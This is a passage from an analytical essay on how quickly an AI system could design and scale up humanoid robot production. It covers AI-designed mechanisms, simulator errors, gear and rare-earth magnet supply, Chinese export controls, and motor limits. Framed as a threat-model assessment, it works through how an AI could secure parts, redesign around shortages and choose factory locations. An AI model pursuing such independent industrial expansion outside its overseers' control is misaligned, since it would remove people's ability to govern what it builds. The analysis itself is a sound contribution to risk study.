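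All four models did worst on mechanisms that depend on contact between parts, such as catching, locking, sliding and letting go. A robot's gears and fingers depend on contact too. A small change in shape can determine whether a latch catches. One of Grok's door latches passed 13 of 15 checks but never relocked the door, because it came to rest on the edge of its strike plate instead of dropping into the opening. Grok fixed it by reshaping the bevel and adding a small shoulder.

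Contact is also slow to simulate. Six seconds of motion in a gear reducer took about 89 minutes to simulate when the software calculated the contact between individual teeth, and each test had a limit of five minutes. The software could therefore replace the teeth with a formula for how rotation passes from one gear to the next. A reducer can pass this simplified test if its layout and ratios are right, but passing is little evidence of whether the teeth would run smoothly or how long they would last.

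### Four gorillas

A robot combines many such mechanisms with motors, wiring and a program. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to design the same small gorilla-shaped robot, with two motors in each limb. Each model received a picture of the shape, a description of two movements, files for the available motors and examples of how such motors are mounted. The researchers then ran 23 checks on one design from each model.

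GPT-5.5's design passed 4 of the 23 checks: 3 of the 10 on parts and assembly, none of the 6 on mechanics and 1 of the 7 on motion. Its upper arm ran into its torso. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15 checks: 6 on parts and assembly, 4 on mechanics and 5 on motion. Its mounting holes were in the right places. The designs from the two models in between, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 5 and 6 checks.

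Testing one design per model can show that a fault occurs but not how often. If a model routes the cables correctly in 19 designs out of 20, a researcher who asks for a single design has a 5 per cent chance of getting the bad one. The 23 checks are also not independent, because one badly placed motor can cause an overlap, a collision during movement and a failed wave. Astra's lead is wide enough that it probably reflects a real improvement, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

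Astra's design failed eight checks, and the other three designs also failed all eight. Four of the checks covered assembly: whether parts still fit when their sizes vary, whether a tool can reach the screws, whether the screws are the right length and grip properly, and whether the assembled robot has unwanted overlaps. The other four covered the strength of the load-bearing parts, cable routing, clearance throughout the movement, and how closely the simulated robot followed the planned motion. Several of these faults would not show in a picture of the finished robot. They may be hard for current models in general to avoid, or the checks may be too strict for anyone's first draft. Running the same checks on an engineer's first draft would show which explanation is right.

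People corrected Astra's remaining faults, printed the parts in ordinary plastic and fitted eight bought motors. The robot then walked and waved, using an external power supply and commands from a computer. Because people made the corrections, the experiment doesn't show whether Astra could have made them itself from the same list of failures. FunCADBench gives some reason to think Astra could have made a few of them.

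Li and colleagues had an AI agent plan robot movements, train a control program to reproduce each one in simulation, examine the result and revise the plan, the training or both. The agent changed the planned movement in 11 of 19 tasks. In one high-stepping walk, the robot lifted two feet at a time and its rear legs collapsed, so the agent revised the plan to lift one foot at a time and move the body to suit. Across the walking tasks, revision cut the typical speed at which the feet slid along the simulated ground from about 7 centimetres per second to just over 1.

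### When the simulator is wrong

Testing and revising a design in software can remove only the faults that the software represents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) with continuum robots, which bend along their length like an elephant's trunk when a motor pulls on a cable. They used GPT-5, a model from 2025, to design 15 robots for each of 14 tasks. When GPT-5 wrote each design in a single attempt, almost none loaded properly and stayed stable in the simulator. When it could revise its designs using the problems the simulator reported, 96.2 per cent were valid. Each design cost about 73 cents and took about nine minutes.

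However, only 26.7 per cent of the robots could do their task after training. The success rate was 79 per cent for pushing a button and zero for brushing a wall with steady pressure. The loop gave GPT-5 feedback on whether a robot was stable and complete but had no good way to report how well it performed, so the loop repaired only faults in stability and completeness.

The researchers built three of the best designs, for catching, gripping and holding a delicate object, and all three worked. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had picked designs that did well in simulation and tasks in which a large base left room for motors. Other designs that did well could not be built as simulated, because their cables passed through solid parts of the robot or their motors had enormous strength but no size, weight or heat.

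Faults like these can be fixed in software. For example, a programmer can add the rule that a cable can't pass through a solid part. A fuller simulation can also reduce a predicted improvement without eliminating it. Starostina and colleagues retested an earlier stent by Astra, whose strain was 25 per cent lower than the original stent's in the simulation that had guided the design. In a fuller simulation that included squeezing the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal, the strain was 14 per cent lower. Each run took between 17 and 39 hours.

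Repair is harder when the simulator uses the right physical rule with a wrong value. Nehme and colleagues began with a simulator based on published data for their toy-brick parts. They built 15 robots that had passed in simulation, and none crossed its real obstacle in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted away from each other. One type of pin, which holds a joint by friction, resisted a torque of 4.5 newton-millimetres, but the simulator had assumed 24.5.

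An AI agent then corrected the simulator, using bench measurements that it had requested and videos of the real runs. The new version gave the right outcome for 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 that the agent had kept aside as a check. Of the new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66 per cent also crossed the real course. On the two easier levels of difficulty the figure was 73 per cent, and it rose to 93 per cent after the agents had seen videos of the failures and redesigned the robots once. (A robot needed only one success in up to three tries, which is a generous standard for a machine that has to work all day.)

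In one of those redesigns, the agent used a failure to improve the simulator as well as the robot. A robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulated friction between the plastic and the bumps until the simulated robot got stuck in the same way. Then it designed a robot with slower, stronger legs on wheels, which crossed both the simulated bumps and the real ones. The rules allowed a change to the simulator only if it reproduced the failure in the video, which made it harder for an agent to adjust the physics to suit its design.

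### What has to be measured

Friction is the clearest example of a value that must be measured on a real part, because it depends on the surfaces, the lubricant and the dirt. Drivetrain losses also have to be measured, by putting the joint on a test bench. The extra gear stage in Arcadian's knee gives its full 100 newton-metres only if the gears lose nothing. If they lose a tenth, the knee gets 90.

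Parts vary, so measuring one is not enough. If one pin resists 4.5 newton-millimetres, pins from the next batch might resist 3 or 6. A simulator can account for this by testing the same robot several times with different values. Nehme and colleagues required each of their redesigns to pass at least three of five simulations in which motor strength and uncertain quantities such as friction varied. But setting a realistic range requires measuring a number of real parts, and some faults appear only in volume production.

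Wear takes the longest to measure. If a joint should last 5,000 hours, testing it day and night at normal load takes about seven months. Testing a hundred joints at once gives a better idea of how much they differ, but it doesn't shorten the test. Engineers can overload a joint to wear it out sooner, but then they are less sure that it failed for the same reason it would in use. The experiments described here covered only short runs, so they offer no evidence on whether an AI system can design a joint that lasts.

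These measurements require parts, instruments and physical work, but no new discoveries, and an AI system can reduce how many it needs by running simulations. Nehme and colleagues' agents ran about 120 simulations for every robot that people built. As the simulator becomes more accurate, people spend less time building robots that don't work.

### How many rounds, and how long?

Inconsistent design seems much more likely to require extra test cycles than to impose a lasting limit. In most of these studies, a model that received a useful report of its failures fixed a good share of them, and better reports led to more repairs. The models are also improving. Most of the remaining faults were ones that the tests missed or described poorly, or that were too complex to fix in the time allowed. The tests and reports can be improved, and the time extended, without any new kind of machine.

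Each round of buying and assembling parts for a small humanoid would take roughly ten days at the pace of Chi and colleagues' robot. If an AI system needed ten rounds, one after another, development would take a little over three months. Many faults need only a new bracket, which a printer can make overnight, and a team could build several versions at once. A custom gearbox would slow development, since each revision has to wait for the supplier. In the terms of the magnet and gear-grinder example, development time is a delay before production starts. Once the design works, the factory can copy it without repeating the rounds.

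All of these machines are far simpler than a humanoid, which weakens this argument. The gorilla has eight joints, all bending in the same direction, and no battery, while Arcadian has nineteen joints. The models in FunCADBench did worst on complexity. Adding parts also creates more ways for parts to interfere with one another, so the number of rounds could grow faster than the number of parts. Ten rounds is a guess, and thirty would take nearly ten months.

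The builders of Arcadian and the Berkeley robot got small humanoids to walk by designing, testing and revising, so the method still works at that level of complexity. These experiments do not show how many rounds an AI system would need for a humanoid, or how much human help it would need with the last few faults. It would also need real parts for every physical round, and the parts a humanoid depends on are harder to get than toy bricks and printed plastic.

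## Which parts and materials would run out or be withheld?

Chi and colleagues ordered the parts for one small humanoid from online shops and received most of them within a week. But an order for a million humanoids would exceed the world's annual production of some parts.

A shortage can have three causes. The ground may hold too little of an element. There may be too few plants to refine the ore, even if it is plentiful, or too few machines that can cut the finished part accurately enough. Or the part's owner, or the owner's government, may refuse to sell it. The remedy depends on the cause. More factories will end a shortage of gears in a few years, but they cannot increase the amount of neodymium in the ground. A government that refuses to sell can reverse that decision within a day.

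### How many humanoids today's parts allow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates how many humanoid robots the present supply of parts would allow. It lists the parts of a low- to medium-priced humanoid and divides the estimated annual world output of each part by the number needed per robot. Manufacturers produce about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers give the same result, at about 2 million a year and four per robot. The last column of the table extends the calculation to 10 million humanoids a year.

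| Part | Humanoids a year that present output allows | Growth needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 | 7 times |
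| Ball screws and lead screws | 2,500,000 | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2 times |

Production is still well below these ceilings. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids, a thirtieth of what the supply of reducers allows. NDTV Profit cites a forecast in The Economist that Chinese companies would sell around 50,000 in 2026. At six planetary reducers each, those robots would use a tenth of the world's output of these reducers.

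The real ceiling is lower than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes to robots, and makers of machine tools and industrial arms need them too. If existing customers kept half, the ceiling would be 250,000 humanoids. Four-legged robots also use planetary reducers, at four each on Epoch's figures, so the roughly 81,000 made in 2025 would already account for another tenth of the supply. For sensors, screws and motors, the ceilings are probably higher than the table suggests. Public data on their production are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think their own estimates are too low.

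Most of a humanoid's other parts are plentiful. Each year the world makes about 7 billion cameras, 31 billion tiny motion sensors and tens of billions of bearings. A million humanoids would need less than a thousandth of the cameras. The world also makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and 10 million humanoids carrying 2 kilowatt-hours each would use 1 per cent of that.

The limits in the upper rows of the table are close together. If reducer makers quadrupled their output of all three types, there would be enough gears for 2 million humanoids, but the supply of torque sensors and position sensors would limit production to 1.25 million, and there would be enough roller screws for only 1.5 million. To build millions of humanoids, an AI system would have to get half a dozen industries to expand at about the same time.

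### Why precision gears are scarce

Although gears are an old technology, they would run out before motors or sensors because they are hard to make accurately enough. Suppose a robot's elbow carries a forearm and hand half a metre long, and the reducer in the elbow has one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) of play. The hand can then move about 0.15 mm while the motor stands still. In a gear 40 mm across, one arcminute of play is a gap of about 6 micrometres between the teeth, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair. The gear has to keep that gap for thousands of hours while carrying the weight of the arm.

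Each type of reducer is hard to make for a different reason. A planetary reducer suits heavily loaded joints such as the thigh. Its central gear drives several smaller gears around it, which share the load. If one of them sits slightly out of place, it carries more than its share and wears out first. In a cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc round the inside of a ring of pins. Many lobes share the load, but only if the disc matches the pins all the way round.

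A strain wave reducer, the compact type found in wrists and fingers, works by bending a thin steel cup with teeth on its outer surface. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, and the plug presses the cup's teeth into a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the cup moves back two teeth for every turn of the plug, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1. Each turn also flexes the steel twice, or 6,000 times a minute at 3,000 revolutions per minute, so a small flaw in the metal can grow into a crack.

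Making robot gears doesn't require a scientific advance. Denain and Rivière point out that gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, while chip makers work to nanometres. A gear factory also needs no clean room. The established gear makers are Japanese. Their Chinese competitors accept lower margins and are in the same industrial districts as the firms that assemble robots, so they can try out changes quickly.

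World totals don't show local shortages, however. According to World Journal, a US Chinese-language newspaper, American factories mass-produce actuators for aircraft and cars but not enough that suit humanoids, and American robot makers depend heavily on Japan for some of the gearing. The Texan company Apptronik has designed about 80 different actuators for its humanoid, Apollo. Companies may cause some of the shortage themselves by designing robots around custom actuators, which they can't simply replace with another supplier's. Arcadian's designers ruled out custom actuators from the start, and an AI system could do the same.

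### Hands, and how fast gear output could grow

The humanoid on Epoch's list does not have very dexterous hands. The ceilings imply that it contains 22 reducers, of which six are planetary, four cycloidal and twelve strain wave. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands that complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If tripling added 44 strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of them, and current output would be enough for only about 214,000 humanoids a year instead of a million. Finger gears are also much smaller than the robot's other gears, so a factory that makes shoulder gears may not be able to make them.

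Builders can avoid this problem by giving robots simpler hands. Much of the early work for humanoids is likely to be in warehouses and light manufacturing, which doesn't require a full human hand, and the company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with plain two-fingered grippers and better software. It is less clear whether simple grippers are good enough to build robots, because wiring and small fasteners are among the harder jobs for them.

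Reducer makers already plan to expand. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of output by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 as reasonable minimums, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers would pay almost anything for them. That would allow 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, three years after the shock in their scenario.

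A tenfold increase in three years means multiplying output by about 2.2 every year, and a thirtyfold increase means multiplying it by 3.1. In Denain and Rivière's historical cases, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War and that of tanks 4.5-fold, but Soviet tank output grew only 1.9-fold a year. American and European output of artillery shells has grown 1.7-fold a year since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The upper end of the range would therefore need growth like that of the American war economy, in which the government could command production and manufacturers could convert existing car factories. However, robots that replace most manual labour would be worth far more to their makers than any of these products. The estimate also assumes that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion. An AI system might plan it better, but it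 would still need gear-cutting machines and time to build new factories.

The supply of reducers would limit production to about half a million humanoids a year if nobody had prepared, but a few years of determined investment would raise that limit to several million.

### What a magnet does for a motor

Gears come from factories that many countries could build. The magnets inside the motors depend on a much more concentrated industry.

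In a typical robot motor, current flows through copper windings close to a set of permanent magnets, and the force between them turns the shaft. That force is proportional to the magnets' field strength times the current, so a motor with a field half as strong needs twice the current for the same torque. Because heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, the windings then give off four times as much heat. A designer who wants a small motor that does not overheat therefore chooses the strongest magnets available. These are usually NdFeB magnets, made from an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron in which praseodymium often replaces some of the neodymium.

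The current in a motor's windings creates a magnetic field that partly opposes the field of the magnets. If an NdFeB magnet is hot, this can permanently remove some of its magnetism and weaken the motor. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium make the alloy harder to demagnetise. *Rare Earth Elements*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives 230 °C as the limit for the most resistant magnets. A knee motor that works hard inside a closed housing is more likely to need these additives than a motor that turns the head.

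All four metals are rare earths, a family of 17 chemically similar elements. Neodymium and praseodymium are light rare earths, while dysprosium and terbium are heavy ones, which are scarcer and come from fewer places. Myanmar mined over 40 per cent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024. The industry there is informal and sends its ore to China, and border closures at the end of that year interrupted the trade.

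### Magnets for ten million humanoids

Estimates of how much magnet material a humanoid contains come mostly from trade sources, and they don't agree well. SMM's *2025 NdFeB Market* gives 2 to 4 kg for an Optimus. CursDeGuvernare, a Romanian business site, gives about 4.5 kg for a humanoid, in an article based on one that promotes a rare earth company. Market participants quoted in Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* expect 890,000 humanoids to use around 3,200 tonnes in 2030, or 3.6 kg each. The same participants put present use at under 35 tonnes, in a year when they expect at least 50,000 robots, which would be less than 0.7 kg each. The tonnage and the robot count may be for different years, or many of today's humanoids may be small, like Arcadian. An estimate of 4 kg seems fair for a full-sized robot but too high for a small one.

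If each humanoid used 4 kg of magnets, making 10 million a year would take 40,000 tonnes. The nearest thing to an official total for magnet output comes from China's rare earth industry association, since the US Geological Survey's yearly summary covers only ore. Argus Media's *Viewpoint* reports that the association expected China to produce about 300,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets in 2024. According to the IEA, China made 94 per cent of the world's sintered magnets (the pressed and baked kind that good motors use) that year. If that share holds for the whole 300,000 tonnes, the world made about 320,000 tonnes, and the humanoids would need an eighth of that.

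The share could be higher if the industry association counted blanks, the larger pieces from which makers cut finished magnets. JL MAG, a large Chinese producer, made about 34,400 tonnes of blanks and sold 25,300 tonnes of finished magnets in 2025, according to Asian Metal's *JL MAG posts record rare earth magnet sales in 2025*. At that ratio, finished output would be about a quarter smaller than the association's figure, and the humanoids would need about a sixth of it.

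The IEA's metal statistics provide a check that does not depend on magnet counts. NdFeB is roughly 30 per cent rare earth by weight, so 40,000 tonnes of magnets contain about 12,000 tonnes of rare earth metal. The world used 194,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, and the four magnet metals made up about half of that. The magnets would therefore again take about an eighth of the magnet metals the world used that year.

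An eighth of world output is a large new order, but the industry has already filled a larger one for electric cars. An electric car's motor contains 2 to 4 kg of these magnets, about as much as a humanoid. Car makers sold some 300,000 electric cars in 2014 and over 17 million in 2024, and the IEA describes the rare earth market of that decade as well supplied. JL MAG alone expects to have capacity for 60,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2027. If it filled that capacity and lost the same share in cutting, it would sell up to about 19,000 tonnes more than in 2025, nearly half of what 10 million humanoids need. Magnet supply would therefore limit production at this scale in China only briefly, if at all.

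The same 40,000 tonnes would be a large share of supply outside China. Metal, alloy and magnet projects announced there by early 2026 would produce about 18,000 tonnes a year by 2035, measured as rare earth content. Ten million humanoids would take two-thirds of that, and car makers, wind turbine makers and armed forces want the same magnets. Mining is easier to expand than the later stages of production. China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but refined 91 per cent of them, and the IEA expects magnet making to remain the main obstacle for countries that want their own supply. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that refining capacity outside China is growing but still small.

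The ground holds enough rare earths for production at this scale. *Rare Earths*, the US Geological Survey's summary (Johnston, 2026), estimates that mines produced 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxides in 2025 and that reserves exceed 85 million tonnes. At that rate the reserves would last more than 200 years, and they include only what companies could mine at a profit today.

### Magnets for ten billion

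Elon Musk has projected 10 billion robots by 2040. Ryan Castilloux, head of the consultancy Adamas Intelligence, estimated that building them would take more than 100 times current world production of NdFeB magnets, more than 10 times that of lithium, and 4 times that of copper, according to Ekonomim's *Robot üretimindeki artış metal kıtlığı nedeniyle yavaşlayabilir*.

The estimate appears to compare the magnets needed for the whole fleet with one year's output, so magnet factories would not necessarily have to grow a hundredfold. At 4 kg each, 10 billion robots would contain 40 million tonnes of magnets, 125 times the 320,000 tonnes the world makes in a year. Building them over 20 years would require 2 million tonnes a year, about six times present output. Finishing by 2040 would require about nine times present output.

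This is the only scale in these calculations at which the amount of rare earths in the ground, rather than the number of factories, could limit how many robots exist. Forty million tonnes of magnets contain about 12 million tonnes of rare earth metal, or 14 million tonnes of oxide, nearly all of it neodymium and praseodymium. The 85 million tonnes of reserves include every rare earth. If neodymium and praseodymium make up a fifth of them, as is typical of big light rare earth deposits, known reserves hold about 17 million tonnes of the two. A fleet larger than the human population would use most of that. Even this limit is soft, because reserves grow when prices rise and people look for more.

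### When a government refuses to sell

China limited its rare earth exports in 2010, and prices rose as much as tenfold. The World Trade Organization later ruled against the restrictions, and China removed them. Since 4 April 2025, China has required exporters to apply for a licence to ship seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium, along with the metals, compounds and magnets that contain them. The controls cover heat-resistant NdFeB magnets but not those made without these elements.

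Exports fell sharply in April and May. Car makers in the United States and Europe ran short of magnets, and some stopped production lines. A few weeks after the controls began, Musk told investors that they had affected Optimus production, according to CursDeGuvernare and NDTV Profit. Neither outlet reports how many robots were lost. Optimus did not enter production until August 2026, according to NDTV Profit, and a robot still in development can be late for many reasons besides magnets.

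Exports recovered once the licences came through. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025, according to the IEA, compared with a record 58,152 tonnes in 2024. Adamas Intelligence's *Exportations record d'aimants à base de terres rares en provenance de Chine* gives the 2024 figure, based on customs data that also cover some alloys. The licensing measure shut car factories and delayed exports by a few months, but it hardly reduced the year's total. Magnets made outside China still cost noticeably more.

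In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to the list and announced that exporters of refining equipment would need a licence. From December, products made in other countries would also need a Chinese licence if they contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese rare earth technology. An actuator assembled in Germany with Chinese magnets could have fallen under this rule. China suspended these measures in November 2025, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

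The April 2025 licence requirements were never part of the truce. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article of 1 December, describes them as still in force. They have become easier to meet, since China now gives some exporters general licences instead of judging every shipment. A separate Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund calls the extension "not an elimination of China's export-control regime" and notes that sales to American military users remain forbidden.

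In mid-2026 the United States banned imports of Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, citing cybersecurity and national security. From 1 January 2027, stricter rules will limit the Defense Department's purchases of NdFeB and samarium-cobalt magnets from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Civilian companies can still buy Chinese magnets. But NDTV Profit, which reports both measures, notes that military suppliers will now compete with everyone else for the few magnets made elsewhere, so the rule could make those magnets scarcer for robot makers too.

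A robot maker could easily afford ten times the normal price for rare earths, but paying more doesn't help if the seller needs a licence and can't get one. The 4 kg of magnets in a humanoid take about 1.4 kg of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, which costs about $100 at Johnston's average 2025 price of $69 a kilogram. If the price tripled, the robot would cost $200 more. The effect on a car is smaller still, at 0.1 per cent of the cost according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*.

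A buyer's location matters more than how much it can pay. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou needs no export licence to use Chinese magnets, and the American import ban affects it only if it wants to sell in the United States. For a factory in Texas, the same magnets might arrive late or not at all. An AI system that could choose where to build would face very few of these obstacles in China, but it would need Chinese firms and officials to accept it as a customer.

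### Ways round a shortage

An AI system short of one part could change the design, find the part elsewhere, or get somebody to make more of it. Changing the design is quickest. A new motor or gearbox might take a few months to build and test.

Switching to another strong magnet would help little. Samarium-cobalt magnets withstand heat better than NdFeB, so the robot would perform well, but they cost more and samarium is among the seven elements that need a licence. China can also restrict a substitute soon after manufacturers turn to it. After April 2025, many magnet makers began to replace dysprosium and terbium with holmium, another heavy rare earth, and in October China added holmium to its list. That control is among those now suspended.

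Magnets with little or no heavy rare earth are a better option for many joints, but the motor must run cooler, so it must be larger, be better cooled or do less work. Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026) notes that light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several applications. China also makes magnets based on cerium, a cheap by-product of neodymium mining. These magnets are weaker, but output rose from 80,000 tonnes in 2023 to between 90,000 and 100,000 in 2024.

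Ferrite magnets, the cheap ceramic kind found in loudspeakers, contain no rare earths. Their field is roughly a third as strong as that of rare-earth magnets, so a motor needs about three times the volume to give the same torque without extra heat. A robot with 30 motors of 0.3 kg each would gain 18 kg if every motor tripled in weight, and its legs would need still stronger motors to carry the load. The extra weight hardly matters for a machine bolted to the floor.

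Many factory machines use motors without permanent magnets. These motors either create the rotor's magnetic field with electric current or have a rotor shaped so that the windings pull it round. The IEA estimates that magnet motors save 20 to 40 per cent of the energy that ordinary motors use. If motors consumed all of a robot's energy, a battery that lasts 30 minutes with magnet motors would last 18 to 24 minutes with ordinary ones.

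Designers can also use simpler gears in exchange for more magnet material. If a robot's knee must deliver 100 newton-metres, the motor must supply 2 newton-metres with a 50-to-1 reducer, or 10 with a simpler 10-to-1 reducer. The stronger motor has about five times the volume and needs about five times as much magnet material. A higher gear ratio saves magnets but makes the joint slower, unless the motor can spin faster. The choice depends on which shortage is worse that year, and an optimiser given the prices and waiting times could make it.

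Small robots can use cheaper gears. Chi and colleagues printed the gears for their robot, so it contains no bought reducers. But plastic gears wear quickly and could not carry a full-sized humanoid. Replacing legs with wheels saves more reducers, because planetary reducers go mainly into heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base therefore needs far fewer of them. It can't climb stairs, but few factory jobs require that.

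Recycling meets less of an industry's demand when the industry is growing quickly. China already has the capacity to recover over 80,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide a year from magnet scrap, according to Argus Media's *China's recycled rare earth output falls in 2024*, but most recycled material today is waste from magnet factories, so the supply cannot grow unless magnet production does. Old robots will not supply much material for a long time. If robots last ten years and yearly production grows tenfold in that time, the robots scrapped this year contain at most a tenth of the magnets that this year's new ones need. The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the need for mined rare earths by up to 35 per cent, but not until 2050.

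Building new plants is the full remedy, but it is slow outside China. The IEA estimates that meeting demand there would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, a modest sum for so many countries. Equipment and know-how are harder to get than money. *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, the IEA's summary of its findings, explains that few firms outside China make the furnaces, presses and separation cells, and that delivery can take several years. It also lists gaps in practical knowledge, such as how to make magnets that meet industrial specifications. China has banned the export of its refining technology since 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. An AI system might rediscover some of that knowledge by experiment, but it would need a plant to experiment in.

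Developing a new supply of magnets can take years. General Motors agreed in 2021 to buy magnets from the mining company MP Materials, but CursDeGuvernare reports that General Motors began testing magnets from the new Texas plant only five years later. Production of heavy rare earths is further behind. Johnston found that at least five American companies were building the capacity to process them in 2025, but none produced them steadily in commercial quantities.

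| Workaround | Cost in performance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Samarium-cobalt magnets | Little, and better in heat | Months, but needs the same Chinese licences |
| Magnets without heavy rare earths | Motor must run cooler | Months |
| Ferrite magnets | Motor about three times as large | Months |
| Motors without magnets | Shorter battery life, heavier motor | Months |
| Printed gears | Faster wear, small robots only | Weeks |
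| Wheels instead of legs | No stairs or rough ground | Months |
| Recycling | None | Decades to have a large effect |
| Expanded magnet plants in China | None | About two years |
| New magnet plants elsewhere | None | About five years |

The redesign times assume that the first alternative works after a few rounds of testing. Experience after 2010 suggests that such changes together reduce demand substantially. Japan's government and industry worked together to use less of these metals, and the country's total rare earth demand fell 30 per cent below its 2010 level.

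A buyer can also stock up before a supplier refuses to sell. Magnets keep for years, and the 40 tonnes needed for 10,000 full-sized humanoids would fit into two shipping containers. The American government's plan for 2025 allowed it to buy up to 450 tonnes of magnet blocks for its stockpile, enough for more than 100,000 humanoids if no material were lost in cutting. Ten thousand humanoids would also need 60,000 planetary reducers, 2 per cent of a year's world output. These shortages would hardly slow a project of that size if it ordered early, but a project aiming for millions of robots a year would face nearly all of them.

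## What limits the work that robot hardware can do?

Even with all the reducers and magnets it needed, an AI system would be limited by what the finished robots could do. Motors overheat, batteries run down and fingers break, which limits how much a robot can lift and for how long. These limits determine how much work each robot adds to a factory, and so how many robots and repairs a given output requires.

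### Torque and heat

A load's torque on a joint is its weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. If a robot holds 10 kg at 0.6 m from its shoulder, the shoulder must supply 10 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 59 newton-metres. The shoulder must also support the arm itself, which adds about 12 newton-metres if the arm weighs 4 kg and its centre of mass is 0.3 m from the shoulder.

Doubling the load on a motor doubles the current it needs and quadruples the heat it produces, because heat rises with the square of the current. A motor holding a load in place does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it uses turns into heat.

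Suppose a shoulder motor gives off 20 watts of heat when holding 5 kg, ignoring the arm's own weight, and each watt raises the motor's temperature by 1.5 °C. The motor settles at 30 °C above room temperature. With 10 kg, it gives off 80 watts and settles at 120 °C above room temperature, or 145 °C in a 25 °C room. Many NdFeB magnets permanently lose some of their magnetism before they get that hot. A real motor would get even hotter, because copper's resistance increases as it warms.

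A motor takes time to heat up, so the robot can still lift the 10 kg briefly. If it holds the load a quarter of the time and rests in between, the average heat is the same as for holding 5 kg all day. A ten-minute demonstration is therefore poor evidence of how a robot will perform over a full shift. *Ruka-v2* (2026) reports a five-hour test of an open-source hand in which the motors warmed up for about half an hour, and none exceeded its safe limit by the end.

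Designers can fit a larger motor, which weighs more, or add cooling. The hand in *ORCA* (2025) has fans beside its motors. A brake also helps because it holds a load without current. In the *CRAFT* (2026) hand, cables called tendons pull the fingers. Friction along the cables acts as a brake, so the motors need less torque to hold an object, but the friction also makes fine movements harder to control.

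### What a higher gear ratio costs

A higher gear ratio lets a small motor supply 59 newton-metres using little current, but it also increases the joint's inertia, or resistance to a change in speed. With a ratio of N to 1, the rotor (the motor's spinning part) turns N times as fast as the joint, so it must also accelerate N times as much. The gears multiply the torque this takes by N, so the rotor's inertia, measured at the joint, is N² times its actual value.

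The table shows this for an invented motor whose rotor has an inertia of 0.00002 kg·m², ignoring friction in the gears.

| Gear ratio | Motor torque needed for 59 N·m | Heat, compared with 100 to 1 | Rotor's inertia at the joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 5.9 N·m | 100 times | 0.002 kg·m² |
| 30 to 1 | 2.0 N·m | 11 times | 0.018 kg·m² |
| 100 to 1 | 0.59 N·m | 1 | 0.2 kg·m² |

At a gear ratio of 100 to 1, the rotor resists movement slightly more than a 2 kg weight held 0.3 m from the joint does. For a given motor, changing the ratio to cut heat raises the inertia at the joint by the same factor. Reducing both requires a motor that produces more torque for the same heat and rotor inertia. Because inertia grows with the square of the ratio, the extra 2.5-to-1 gear stage in Arcadian's knee multiplies the inertia of everything on its motor side by 6.25.

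Inertia matters most when the robot touches something. If the arm hits a table or a person, the spinning rotor keeps pushing the arm onward. The controller can reverse the current, but it needs time to react. A hand 0.6 m from a joint that turns at 2 radians per second moves at 1.2 metres per second, so it travels 24 mm in the 20 milliseconds between two commands from a main computer like Arcadian's.

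A highly geared joint is also hard to push from outside. In the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) calls a joint backdrivable if an outside force can move it through its gears. Such a joint gives way when it meets an obstacle, and engineers can simulate it more accurately. Springs between the motor and the joint are another remedy. Pei describes an older German hand with elastic drives that survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer and could move its fingers more than five times as fast as its motors alone could.

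### How long a battery lasts

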